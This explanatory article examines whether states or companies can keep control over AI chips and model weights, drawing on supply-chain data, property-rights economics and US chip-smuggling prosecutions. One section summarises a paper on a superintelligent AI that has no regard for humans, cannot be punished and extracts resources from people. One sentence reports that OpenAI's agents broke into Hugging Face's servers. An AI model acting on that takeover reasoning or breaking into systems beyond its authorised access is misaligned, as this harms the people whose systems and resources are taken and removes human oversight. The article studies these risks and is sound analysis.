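# Can a state or company keep control of AI compute and model access?

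## What is controlled, and what would count as stable control

Control over AI compute and model access is the ability to decide who may use the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence, and who may use the resulting models. Compute means processing capacity, most of it specialised chips in data centres. Governments exert this control mainly through export controls, which require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to certain places or people. Companies exert it by choosing their customers and closing accounts. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has tightened and loosened the rules since then. Whether a state or company can keep control for many years depends partly on whether the thing it controls is a machine, a chip, a file or a service.

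### From lithography machine to user

An AI model reaches its users through a long supply chain, and at most stages one party can refuse to supply another. The chain begins with the machines that print circuits. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes a process of hundreds of steps in which a fabrication plant coats a thin disc of silicon with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, and etches away the material that the pattern leaves open. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. ASML can therefore stop a chipmaker from making the most advanced chips. The United States and several allies can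 too, because they control exports of these machines.

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design AI chips, but most designers rely on TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) to make them. TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. It also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. This fast, costly memory comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A memory maker can refuse to supply TSMC, TSMC can refuse a designer, and a designer can refuse a buyer. Huawei turned to a separate manufacturing chain after US export controls restricted its access to TSMC, and its chips made up roughly 6% of the AI chips in Epoch AI's count for 2025.

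The finished chips go into data centres, where thousands of them work together. Because chips differ in performance, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the compute of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so one million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as about 2.3 million. Most of the world's AI compute belongs to the hyperscalers: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, on some definitions, Oracle. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading model developers, own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, so these companies can also refuse to supply the developers.

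Governments have leverage over all these companies. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists ways a state can constrain a firm, such as cutting it off from the electricity grid, state-backed cloud services or semiconductors. It also lists ways the firm can respond, such as moving, or threatening to move, to a country with weaker rules.

In a training run, a developer with enough compute feeds a model very large amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside the model when it makes mistakes. The numbers that record these strengths, called weights, make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run it. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost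 of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Most users of frontier models never receive the weights. They have hosted access, meaning the model stays on its owner's or a partner's servers and the user sends it requests, which the owner can monitor and refuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had used its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Other developers give up this power by releasing open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to the same article, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight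 models instead.

### How concentrated each layer is

A refusal matters little to someone who can buy the same thing elsewhere, so the number and size of suppliers at each link bear on how much a controller can do. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures them with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a standard tool of competition authorities. It is the sum of the squared market shares, scaled so that a monopoly scores 10,000:

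HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s is one supplier's market share, written as a fraction. Ten equal suppliers score 1,000. Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight, so TSMC's share of about 90% of advanced packaging adds about 8,100 points on its own. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. The last column of the table shows this number, calculated from Akimitsu's July 2026 figures.

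| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | largest of three firms, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud infrastructure | three largest firms together, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of frontier models | largest provider, 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

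The figures give a rough idea of how many suppliers a controller would have to command. In EUV lithography, one company's refusal to sell is enough to cut off supply. In memory, all three makers would have to refuse. In cloud services, even if the three largest companies all refused, others would still have 37% of the market. About a dozen providers compete at the model layer, and some of the most used models have open weights.

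This is a working paper by a single author, and its numbers vary in quality. The model figure comes from one day of traffic, 20 July 2026, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, so it leaves out people who use a developer's own app. The cloud figure uses revenue as a proxy for installed chips, and the packaging and memory shares are estimates by market analysts. The index also depends heavily on how models are grouped. When Akimitsu groups frontier models by the developer's country, it rises from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026 (a provisional figure, based on 23 models), because almost all of them come from the United States and China. A state that wanted to control access to capable models would therefore face mainly one rival, while a company would face many.

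Concentration does not by itself prove power, as Akimitsu acknowledges. A large market share gives a company little power if newcomers can enter easily or if the buyer is powerful too. In the AI supply chain, the company at the chokepoint is also often based outside the country that wants to use its position. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean. American control over chips therefore depends on the cooperation of foreign companies and governments, and China, which dominates the refining of several minerals further up the chain, can also refuse to supply them.

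### Chips compared with weights

Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, argue that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI, such as data and algorithms. Besides the concentrated supply chain, they give three reasons:

- Compute is detectable. Training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of chips, which draw large amounts of power.
- Compute is excludable. A chip is a physical object, and a supplier or owner can give it to one user and withhold it from another.
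- Compute is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed and the bandwidth of the links between them.

Large AI computing sites are hard to conceal because of their size. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that xAI's Colossus, the leading machine in March 2025, contained $7 billion of hardware and needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. The power needs of leading machines had been doubling every year. Individual chips are small and valuable (the H100 had a release price of $34,000), so they are much harder to track before they reach a data centre, or if the buyer spreads them across many small sites.

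Chips also go out of date, which helps the controller because anyone evading an embargo has to keep getting new chips. Epoch AI found that a median of 3.9 years passed between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has also grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the world's stock grew at that rate, a country whose own stock stopped growing would fall to about a sixth of its former share in two years.

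Weights are files, and anyone who can read a file can copy it without loss. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve users, points out that a competitor could run or adapt stolen weights at negligible marginal cost. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that the thief saves the cost of research as well as training. Selling access adds to the risk of theft. Training tends to happen on purpose-built clusters under tighter control, whereas a popular model runs on rented chips and in shared data centres in many locations, and its weights stay the same over millions of requests.

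Encryption and secure hardware help, but *AI Security Priorities* warns that even the most advanced systems of this kind rely on dozens of components, and that compromising any one can expose the weights. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic* relays a Financial Times report in which two anonymous sources familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. At that level a company can repel ordinary attacks but remains open to espionage by technically advanced states. Although the sources are anonymous, Anthropic itself concedes that it needs to invest more against advanced state threats.

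Control over chips therefore fails differently from control over model weights. The authorities may find and seize smuggled chips, and a smuggler who wants more must repeat the operation. A single theft of weights can hand over the whole model, and no one can be sure of recovering every copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point about open-weight models, which their developers cannot recall after release. Chip controls still have some force in these cases because serving millions of users takes a great deal of compute, but running a few copies takes far less than training the model did.

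### Three conditions for stable control

Control is stable, in the sense used from here on, if it lasts because the people who could end it do not gain by doing so. That requires three things:

- The controller gains from enforcing it. The gain has to exceed the enforcement cost, meaning what the controller spends on watching, excluding and punishing, including the sales and goodwill it loses.
- Outsiders cannot profitably get round it. They may try diversion (moving legally bought chips to a buyer or country that may not have them), theft of weights, distillation (training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities) or substitution (replacing the controlled chip or model with another source). Evasion may remain possible, provided that it costs more than it brings in.
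- Insiders do not profit from breaking it. Insiders are the people and organisations whose cooperation the controller needs.

This test is an original synthesis that draws on the economic theory of property rights, not an established definition. Who counts as an insider depends on who is in control. For the US government, insiders include Nvidia, which has revenue to lose, and allied governments. For an AI company, the insiders are the employees who can access the model weights and the cloud companies that run the models.

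Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. More effective control makes chips scarcer for those it shuts out, so they will pay smugglers or disloyal employees more. The controller can respond with more policing, but that raises enforcement costs. All three conditions must also keep holding as prices and technology change, so a year of success is weak evidence of stability.

### Products, capabilities and delay

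A state or company can keep control of who uses its model and still lose control of who has the same capabilities. IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in late 2024. The model matched the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023 and cost roughly one-tenth as much to train, thanks to more efficient algorithms and better chips. OpenAI still decided who could use GPT-4, but it could no longer decide who had a model that good.

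Heim and colleagues expect this to happen repeatedly, because progress in algorithms and hardware keeps lowering the compute needed for a given capability. They argue that the most capable models will still come from a small number of developers, as long as more compute keeps producing better ones. On that view, control over compute can preserve a lead even though any particular capability eventually spreads. Some capabilities need little compute from the start. AlphaFold 2, which predicts how proteins fold, took about a hundredth as much compute as models like GPT-4.

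Slowing a rival is also a smaller achievement than excluding it. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. That share is a serious handicap but still enough to train capable models. Export controls don't account for the whole gap, since IAPS also attributes such differences to the enormous capital that leading data centres require. IAPS concludes that US controls restrict access "meaningfully, albeit not perfectly", which describes slowing a rival rather than excluding it.

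How much control is enough depends on its purpose. Some people worry that a government or company able to deny everyone else advanced AI could become impossible to remove, and Heim and colleagues themselves warn that control over compute could entrench authoritarian regimes. Others want to limit dangerous AI by withholding compute from reckless developers. This safety policy may succeed by delaying a dangerous capability for a few years while others prepare defences. A ruler who wants to stay in power by controlling AI must exclude others for decades, unless a lead of a few years is enough to make the exclusion permanent.

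## The economics of enforcing control over something valuable

A ruler or company that wants to keep others from using a valuable resource for decades has to pay for enforcement every year. Economists have studied when this is worth the expense, mostly using examples from hunting grounds, mines and taxation by autocrats. Many treat ownership as something people achieve by keeping others out, with or without legal help. Their work is therefore useful for AI chips and models, where a controller's legal rights often don't apply abroad.

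### When exclusion pays

In *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, Demsetz (1967) argued that property rights develop when the gain from having them becomes larger than the cost. One of his examples was wild game. If anyone may hunt on a stretch of land, a hunter who kills too many animals leaves fewer for everyone else but bears only a small part of that loss. He gains nothing by sparing animals to breed because somebody else will take them. An owner who can keep other hunters out does gain from sparing them, but he has to pay to mark boundaries and catch poachers.

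Demsetz's main evidence comes from the anthropologist Eleanor Leacock, who studied the Montagnais, or Innu, around Quebec. She found no sign of private hunting land in accounts that Jesuit missionaries wrote in the 1630s and 1640s. The fur trade then made pelts more valuable and increased hunting, and by the early 18th century families near Quebec were marking off their own territories. People on the southwestern plains developed nothing similar. Their animals had less commercial value and wandered over wide areas, so keeping them inside a boundary would have been expensive and brought little return. Demsetz counted both facts in his favour, but they also make the comparison less informative, because the regions differed in both the gain from exclusion and its cost. He conceded that a rigorous test would need extensive empirical work.

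A data centre full of chips stays in one place, like the forest animals Demsetz described, while a file of model weights can cross any boundary. Demsetz also discussed farming peoples who exhausted their soil and had to leave it idle for several years. They commonly held rights to the harvested crop but not to the land, because guarding an idle field takes years of effort and yields nothing. Similarly, a developer has little reason to spend heavily on guarding an old AI model once rivals offer equally good ones.

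Umbeck (1977), in *The California Gold Rush*, objected that Demsetz had ignored the cost of establishing exclusive rights. This is partly unfair, since Demsetz used such a cost to explain why the plains had no hunting territories. More importantly, Umbeck argued that the cost of securing property rises with its value, so a rise in value doesn't automatically favour the owner. A more valuable property attracts more thieves, so its owner must spend more on guarding it, and people also bargain harder over who gets it in the first place.

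To predict that rights emerge as value rises, Umbeck had to assume that the cost rises more slowly than the value. His diagram shows the cost as a straight line. If V is the value of the property, a the fixed cost of reaching any agreement and b the extra cost for each extra unit of value, control pays when

V > a + bV, or V > a / (1 − b)

With a fixed cost of 20 and b at 0.5, anything worth more than 40 is worth controlling. At b = 0.9 the threshold rises to 200, and if b is 1 or more, control never pays. Umbeck's assumption may hold for a gold claim, which one miner can watch while he works. It is less certain for model weights, because a more capable model attracts better-equipped thieves, including states, while the file remains just as easy to copy.

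### Legal title and actual control

The economist Yoram Barzel distinguished what people may legally do with a thing from what they can actually do with it. Foss (2007), in *Barzel on Property Rights*, quotes his definition of an economic right as the value a person expects to get from being able to use or exchange an asset. Barzel and Allen later developed this into a theory of how people organise resources in *Economic Analysis of Property Rights*. Their chapter *Economic Property Rights* treats the strength of a right as the probability that the holder's choice about the thing will take effect. Police and courts raise that probability, but legal title is neither necessary nor sufficient for an economic right. A thief has a weak economic right to the goods he holds, and squatters are less secure than legal owners because they expect less help from the police.

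Ownership in this sense almost always falls short in some way:

- It is divided when different people own different attributes of the same thing.
- It is incomplete when a person holds only some of the possible rights, such as the right to use a thing but not to sell it.
- It is imperfect when other people or nature may interfere, so that the probability is below one.

A firm legally owns its office photocopier, but others own part of it in practice. A company with a service contract gains when the machine runs well, so it owns part of what the machine earns. Employees who print their Christmas letters on it are also part-owners, because stopping them would cost the firm too much. A frontier model has similar part-owners. The developer holds the legal title, a cloud company may run the servers, a government may forbid certain customers, and some employees can access the weights.

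Barzel and Allen's approach implies that a sensible owner tolerates some unauthorized use, because preventing the last of it costs more than the losses it would cause. A single case of chip smuggling is therefore weak evidence that export controls are failing. A rise in the share of chips diverted, or in the cost of keeping that share constant, would be stronger evidence.

Besides using force or law, people can offer benefits to get others to respect a claim. Holcombe, another economist, argues that people hold the rights they can claim and enforce, and that this power depends partly on what they can offer in return. A government that needs foreign chip companies to refuse certain buyers can threaten the companies or reward them for cooperating.

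### The California gold fields

Umbeck chose California in 1848 as a place where people had to create property rights without a government's help. Workers found gold there in January, nine days before the United States and Mexico made peace. In February the military governor, Colonel Mason, abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mining rights on public land and did not replace them. Until 1866 the miners were legally trespassers on federal land.

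The government had little means of evicting the miners. California had about 1,059 soldiers in April 1847, and the number fell to about 660 during 1848. The army discharged some of these men at the end of the war, but large numbers deserted. A soldier earned $7 a month, far less than he might hope to make by mining, so the men who could have kept the miners out had more to gain by joining them. An AI company faces a version of this risk when the weights its employees guard become worth far more than their salaries.

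Umbeck uses a model by the economist Steven Cheung to explain what the miners stood to gain from exclusion. Suppose that each miner on a piece of land finds 20 ounces of gold, less one ounce for every miner present, and that he could earn the equivalent of 8 ounces elsewhere. Miners will keep arriving until there are 12, when each finds 8 ounces and does no better than he would elsewhere. With only six miners, each finds 14 ounces, and the group earns 36 ounces more than it would elsewhere. This surplus is a rent, meaning income above what is needed to keep a resource in its use. The six would lose by spending more than this surplus to keep the others out. Publishing a model's weights affects income from AI in a similar way to letting in more miners, because competition between companies offering the same model pushes its price down towards the cost of running it.

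The miners responded with written contracts that assigned claims and provided for their enforcement. Umbeck argues that the power to exclude comes before any other right, because a person who can't exclude others has nothing to sell. In *Might Makes Rights* (1981), he argues that force determines the initial distribution of property, because a miner would reject any agreement that gave him less than he could hold by fighting.

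Others doubt that the miners' rights were secure. Clay and Wright found in *Gold Rush Legacy* that claim jumping, or taking over a claim that someone else held, became the most common way to acquire one. In *Order Without Law?* they describe the gold rush as a race for a few rich deposits, in which the mining codes addressed the rights of claim jumpers as much as those of claim holders. The result was constant insecurity and litigation. Individual miners often lost their claims, but the system of claims lasted, and key parts of the miners' rules later entered state and federal law. Similarly, access to the best AI models could remain restricted while the company that restricts it changes every few years.

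### Contests between rivals

How much an extra guard or an extra smuggler achieves depends on how strongly effort affects the outcome. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two formulas for this. The first, which he took from the economist Gordon Tullock, gives side 1's share of the prize as

p₁ = F₁^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m)

F₁ and F₂ are the two sides' efforts, and p₁ can be read as side 1's share of the prize or as its probability of winning all of it. The exponent m, called decisiveness, measures how much a lead in effort matters. Equal efforts always bring equal shares. A side with twice its rival's effort gets 59% when m is 0.5 (2^0.5 ≈ 1.41, and 1.41/2.41 ≈ 0.59) and 80% when m is 2 (2² = 4, and 4/5 = 0.8).

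The table adds two calculations from the same formula. In the third column, two equal rivals each choose the effort that maximises their winnings minus their costs, given what the other does. Each rival's effort comes to m/4 of the prize. In the last column, one side starts with twice the effort of the other, and both put the same fixed fraction of their winnings into the next round.

| Decisiveness (m) | Share with twice the rival's effort | Spending by each of two equal rivals | Leader's share after three rounds |
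|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 12.5% of the prize | 52% |
| 1 | 67% | 25% | 67% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 99.6% |

When decisiveness is low, the weaker side keeps enough income to go on competing, and the stronger side's advantage shrinks from round to round. Extra effort also brings diminishing returns, so neither side has much reason to escalate. When decisiveness is high, the leader can use its gains to extend its lead, and soon has nearly everything. Equal rivals in such a contest spend heavily, and when the decisiveness parameter m is 2, their combined spending equals the value of the prize. Economists call this spending rent-seeking because it goes into obtaining or keeping a rent and produces nothing.

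In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), Hirshleifer applied the idea to a world with no authority above the contestants. He found that such a system lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and everyone's income stays above the minimum they need to survive. Otherwise it may break down, possibly into a hierarchy. Rivals can therefore lose their independence because one side's advantage grows in a decisive contest, or because of poverty, even when the contest is not very decisive. Examples in a later edition of the essay include miners and claim jumpers in California, gang warfare in Chicago, and animal territories.

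Hirshleifer's second formula uses the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(F₂ − F₁)))

In the difference formula, k has the same role as m in the ratio formula. Under the ratio formula, a side that spends nothing loses everything to an opponent who spends anything. Under the difference formula it keeps something, which Hirshleifer considered more realistic where the loser has refuges, information is imperfect and the winner gets tired or distracted. In one of his examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, and k is 0.04. The first side spends about 66. The second spends nothing but still keeps 6.7% of the prize, because finding and seizing the remainder would cost the first side too much.

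Chip controls probably work roughly as the second formula describes, because smugglers have refuges of this kind. Theft of model weights is more decisive because the thief needs to succeed only once. Neither formula gives a value of m or k for AI, and that value could change with the technology.

### Roving and stationary bandits

A controller that has defeated its rivals still has to decide how much to take from the people under its power. In 1993 the economist Mancur Olson addressed this question by comparing two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit takes everything he finds, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. A stationary bandit has driven the others away and expects to return to the same villages every year. If he takes everything, the villagers will produce only what they can hide or eat. He gains more by taking a regular share, which leaves them a reason to work, and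 he may even pay for roads or protection that raise their output.

Martin McGuire and Olson worked this out mathematically in 1996. They said such a ruler has an "encompassing interest" in his subjects' output, because he loses income when they produce less. In a simple version, output is 1 when the ruler takes nothing and falls to 1 − t when he takes a share t. His revenue is t(1 − t), which is highest when t is one half. A secure ruler therefore takes half of an output that has already fallen by half. He receives a quarter of what the country could produce, his subjects keep a quarter, and the remaining half is never produced.

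A ruler who owns businesses in the country sets a lower tax rate. If he owns a fifth of the economy, he gains t(1 − t) in taxes plus a fifth of what remains after tax, and his best rate falls to 37.5%. If he owns half or more, his best rate is zero, since any tax would cost his businesses more than it brought in. For the same reason, a chip company that holds shares in its customers would have less to gain from charging them high prices.

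The rate of one half depends on how strongly output reacts. If output falls to 1 − at when the ruler takes a share t, his best rate is 1/(2a), up to a maximum of 100%. Subjects who can easily leave or stop working might have an a of 2, and the ruler would then take only a quarter. For subjects who have nowhere to go and must keep producing to survive, a might be 0.5, and the ruler would then take everything. Security in power therefore restrains a ruler only if his subjects are also able to produce less.

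### Thompson's three checks on a predator

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies this literature to an AI far more capable than any human. The AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants resources that people own, such as zinc for making paperclips. The paper begins with a case in which people can still punish the AI. It will trade for the zinc instead of stealing it if the punishment is harsh enough and the threat is credible. The threat is credible only if people would lose less by punishing the theft than by tolerating it. The same test applies to a government that threatens smugglers. If the government would lose more by prosecuting a well-connected company than by letting the chips go, the company has little reason to take the threat seriously.

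Thompson then makes the AI immune to punishment and finds three things that may still restrain it.

The first is exit to rivals. If other equally strong AIs exist, people can move part of their production to one that takes less. An AI that steals everything gains S once and a smaller amount s in every later period, after people have moved. An AI that skims, leaving enough for people to stay, gains T in every period. Skimming is better when

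δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

where δ is patience, the value today of one unit of income in the next period. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, δ must be at least two-thirds.

The second check is a long-term stake, which works even on an AI with no rivals. People can't leave, but they produce less after losing everything, so the same condition holds for a different reason. Thompson expects a superintelligence to satisfy that condition easily, because a digital system with backups has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future.

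The third is withheld future output, and it applies even if the AI has only one chance to take anything. Thompson adapts it from the economist Peter Leeson's work on traders and bandits in late precolonial west central Africa. People produce only what they need to survive, so there is almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance for goods that don't yet exist. It will pay if δ is at least I/E, where E is its gain from trade and I is what it gets by ignoring people.

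In Thompson's analysis, the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. The results depend heavily on the payoffs he assumes. In the credit case, he assumes that people save nothing by taking the advance and not producing, so they have no reason to cheat. In practice, avoiding the work is a strong reason to cheat. All three protections also assume that the AI wants something people make. Thompson's answer is comparative advantage, the idea that even a far more capable producer gains by leaving some tasks to others and focusing on better ones. That shows trade can be worthwhile, but not that people's output would be worth more to the AI than the land and energy they use. If the AI needs nothing from people, his only suggestion is that they pay it to limit the damage it does.

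### From a superintelligence to a state or company

The idea that people can limit control by leaving applies well to companies that sell access to AI models. A developer that charges too much or closes too many accounts loses customers to its many competitors, whereas ASML's customers lack this protection.

Workers who withhold future output may restrain a present-day state more than they would restrain Thompson's AI. A government needs large numbers of skilled people to design chips, run fabrication plants and train models. Many of these people are abroad, and they can stop working or move. Their bargaining power would shrink if AI systems took over the work.

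A long-term stake restrains a controller only if its income depends on what others produce, as with a government that taxes its own AI industry or a company that earns a share of its customers' output. The United States restricts chip exports to China to make Chinese developers less capable, not to tax them, so the fall in output that restrains Olson's ruler is part of its aim. In the simple model, if the controller loses w for every unit its rival produces, its best tax rate rises from one half to (1 + w)/2. The best rate is three-quarters when w is 0.5. When w is 1, the controller prefers a complete embargo, even though that brings in no revenue. This calculation leaves out any losses from Chinese retaliation.

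Unlike a state or company, Thompson's AI also has no disloyal staff. He assumes it is strong enough to control any lesser AIs it delegates work to. States and companies act through officials, soldiers, engineers and suppliers, who have their own interests and may desert, as the soldiers in California did. A state or company is therefore weaker than Thompson's AI and may lose control even when excluding others benefits the organisation as a whole. It is also easier to punish, through courts, elections or sanctions.

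### Impatience, captivity and cheaper enforcement

The argument for restraint assumes a patient ruler, but rulers have good reasons to be impatient. A ruler with an even chance of losing power each year should value next year's income at no more than half of this year's. With the figures above, he would steal everything even if he cared about the distant future. A short technological lead has the same effect. Even without discounting, the ruler in that example earns more through restraint only if he keeps control for more than three periods. A company that expects rivals to match its model within two years might charge as much as it can while the lead lasts.

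Patience can also make conflict more likely. The survey *Economics of Conflict* reports that longer time horizons can lead rivals to fight instead of settling. Beating a rival today may bring an advantage for many years, and a patient contestant values those years more. Thompson's patient AI treats its subjects better, but a patient state facing an equal might have more reason to attack.

If subjects are trapped, a ruler's encompassing interest in what they produce protects them only from the complete destruction of their livelihoods. Thompson accepts that his reasoning would apply equally to a slave-owner, who feeds and educates slaves because they then produce more. The encompassing interest also gives no reason to expect the ruler to fall. A ruler who takes half and leaves people able to live may last longer than one who takes everything, because his subjects have less to gain from a dangerous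 revolt. Being able to leave doesn't help if every controller offers similar terms, and Thompson lists collusion among the AIs as one way for people to become trapped.

All these results would change if watching and excluding people became much cheaper. In Umbeck's formula, cutting the fixed cost from 20 to 5, with b still at 0.5, lowers the threshold for control from 40 to 10, so a controller would start to guard things it had left open. If cheaper guarding also reduced b, the threshold would fall further. AI may lower these costs by reading communications, tracking shipments and replacing guards who might desert, but it could also help evaders. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a speculative essay, predicts that AI will dramatically change the costs of monitoring and enforcement, and that slow governments will lose functions to private organisations as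 a result. The property-rights theory doesn't show which side would benefit more, because it takes the costs of guarding and stealing as given.

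## Chip smuggling under the US export controls

The US restrictions on AI chips give some evidence of how hard it is in practice to guard chips and to steal them. Court documents describe how smugglers got restricted chips into China, and researchers have combined these documents with press reports to estimate how many chips arrived. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that smugglers have supplied a large part of China's AI compute.

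### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued a rule that restricted chips based on their arithmetic performance (calculations per second) and network bandwidth (how fast they exchange data with other chips). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on China and technology, describes how Nvidia worked around the rule. The rule covered Nvidia's A100, so the company designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with slower connections but about the same calculation speed as the A100 and H100. Chinese customers bought roughly 120,000 of each in about a year.

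In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted the A800 and H800 too, and set much stricter limits on arithmetic performance. It also controlled more types of chipmaking equipment and extended the licence requirement for such equipment to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary, *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic performance but a lot of memory bandwidth, which suited it to running trained models. BIS began requiring a licence to export the H20 in April 2025. US policy has since moved towards licensed sales, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips.

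Until late 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy chips almost as good as the best, so they had little reason to pay smugglers. ChinaTalk therefore assumes that most smuggling began in 2024. Some later deals were not clearly smuggling. Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips in data centres abroad without breaking the rules, and some bought servers through subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. Asia Times reports that BIS issued guidance against these purchases on 31 May 2026, stating that sellers need a licence for any buyer whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in China or Macau, wherever the buyer is.

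### How diversion works

The largest case concerns servers from a US manufacturer, widely believed to be Supermicro. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the alleged scheme:

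1. Liaw and Chang told executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use.
2. The manufacturer shipped the servers, many of them assembled in the United States, to Taiwan and then on to Company-1.
3. Company-1 used a logistics firm to repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.
4. The defendants and Company-1 gave the manufacturer false documents showing Company-1 as the end user.

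The defendants also allegedly set out thousands of non-working dummy servers to satisfy the manufacturer's auditors in August 2025, and later used some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. According to the indictment, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker removing labels and serial numbers with a hair dryer and sticking them on the dummies. An inspector who only counts servers and reads labels can miss the substitution, which is one reason some people want chips that report their own location.

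Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that most of them went to China, but the only amount they specify is at least $510 million worth over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to smuggle goods (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a conspiracy existed, but it doesn't prove the case against Liaw or Chang or show how many servers reached China. Supermicro is not a defendant. The company said in August, after an independent review, that its current senior management had not known of the scheme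 (UA.News, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*).

The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes Operation Gatekeeper, in which a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. They falsified the shipping papers, and Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in transfers from China.

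Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, but the charges were still unproven when the department announced them in December 2025. Prosecutors allege that Gong's associates bought chips through people who posed as customers in the United States or in countries where exports need no licence. Workers in US warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and exported the chips as generic computer parts. The authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash during the operation.

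A supplier earns the same revenue whether a customer keeps the servers it buys or sends them to China, so smuggling mainly harms the US government. To prevent it, the supplier's compliance staff may have to question some of the company's best customers. More seriously, the Supermicro indictment alleges that a board member helped deceive the company's compliance staff.

### How much compute smugglers have moved

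Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI compute and about a third of China's. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's compute at the bottom of the interval and more than half at the top. These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

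Epoch AI combined two models, one of which, the diversion model, starts with public allegations from 2024 and 2025. These cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case accounts for about 141,000 of the H100-equivalents and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, for about 111,000. Together, the two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total, and no court has fully tested either. The Megaspeed figure is based on a Bloomberg report that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China. For Hao Global, it counts only the 1,776 chips that the plea deal indicates arrived.

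After discounting the allegations for error, the model divides by the detection rate, meaning the share of smuggled compute that has come to public notice:

total smuggled = known smuggled / detection rate

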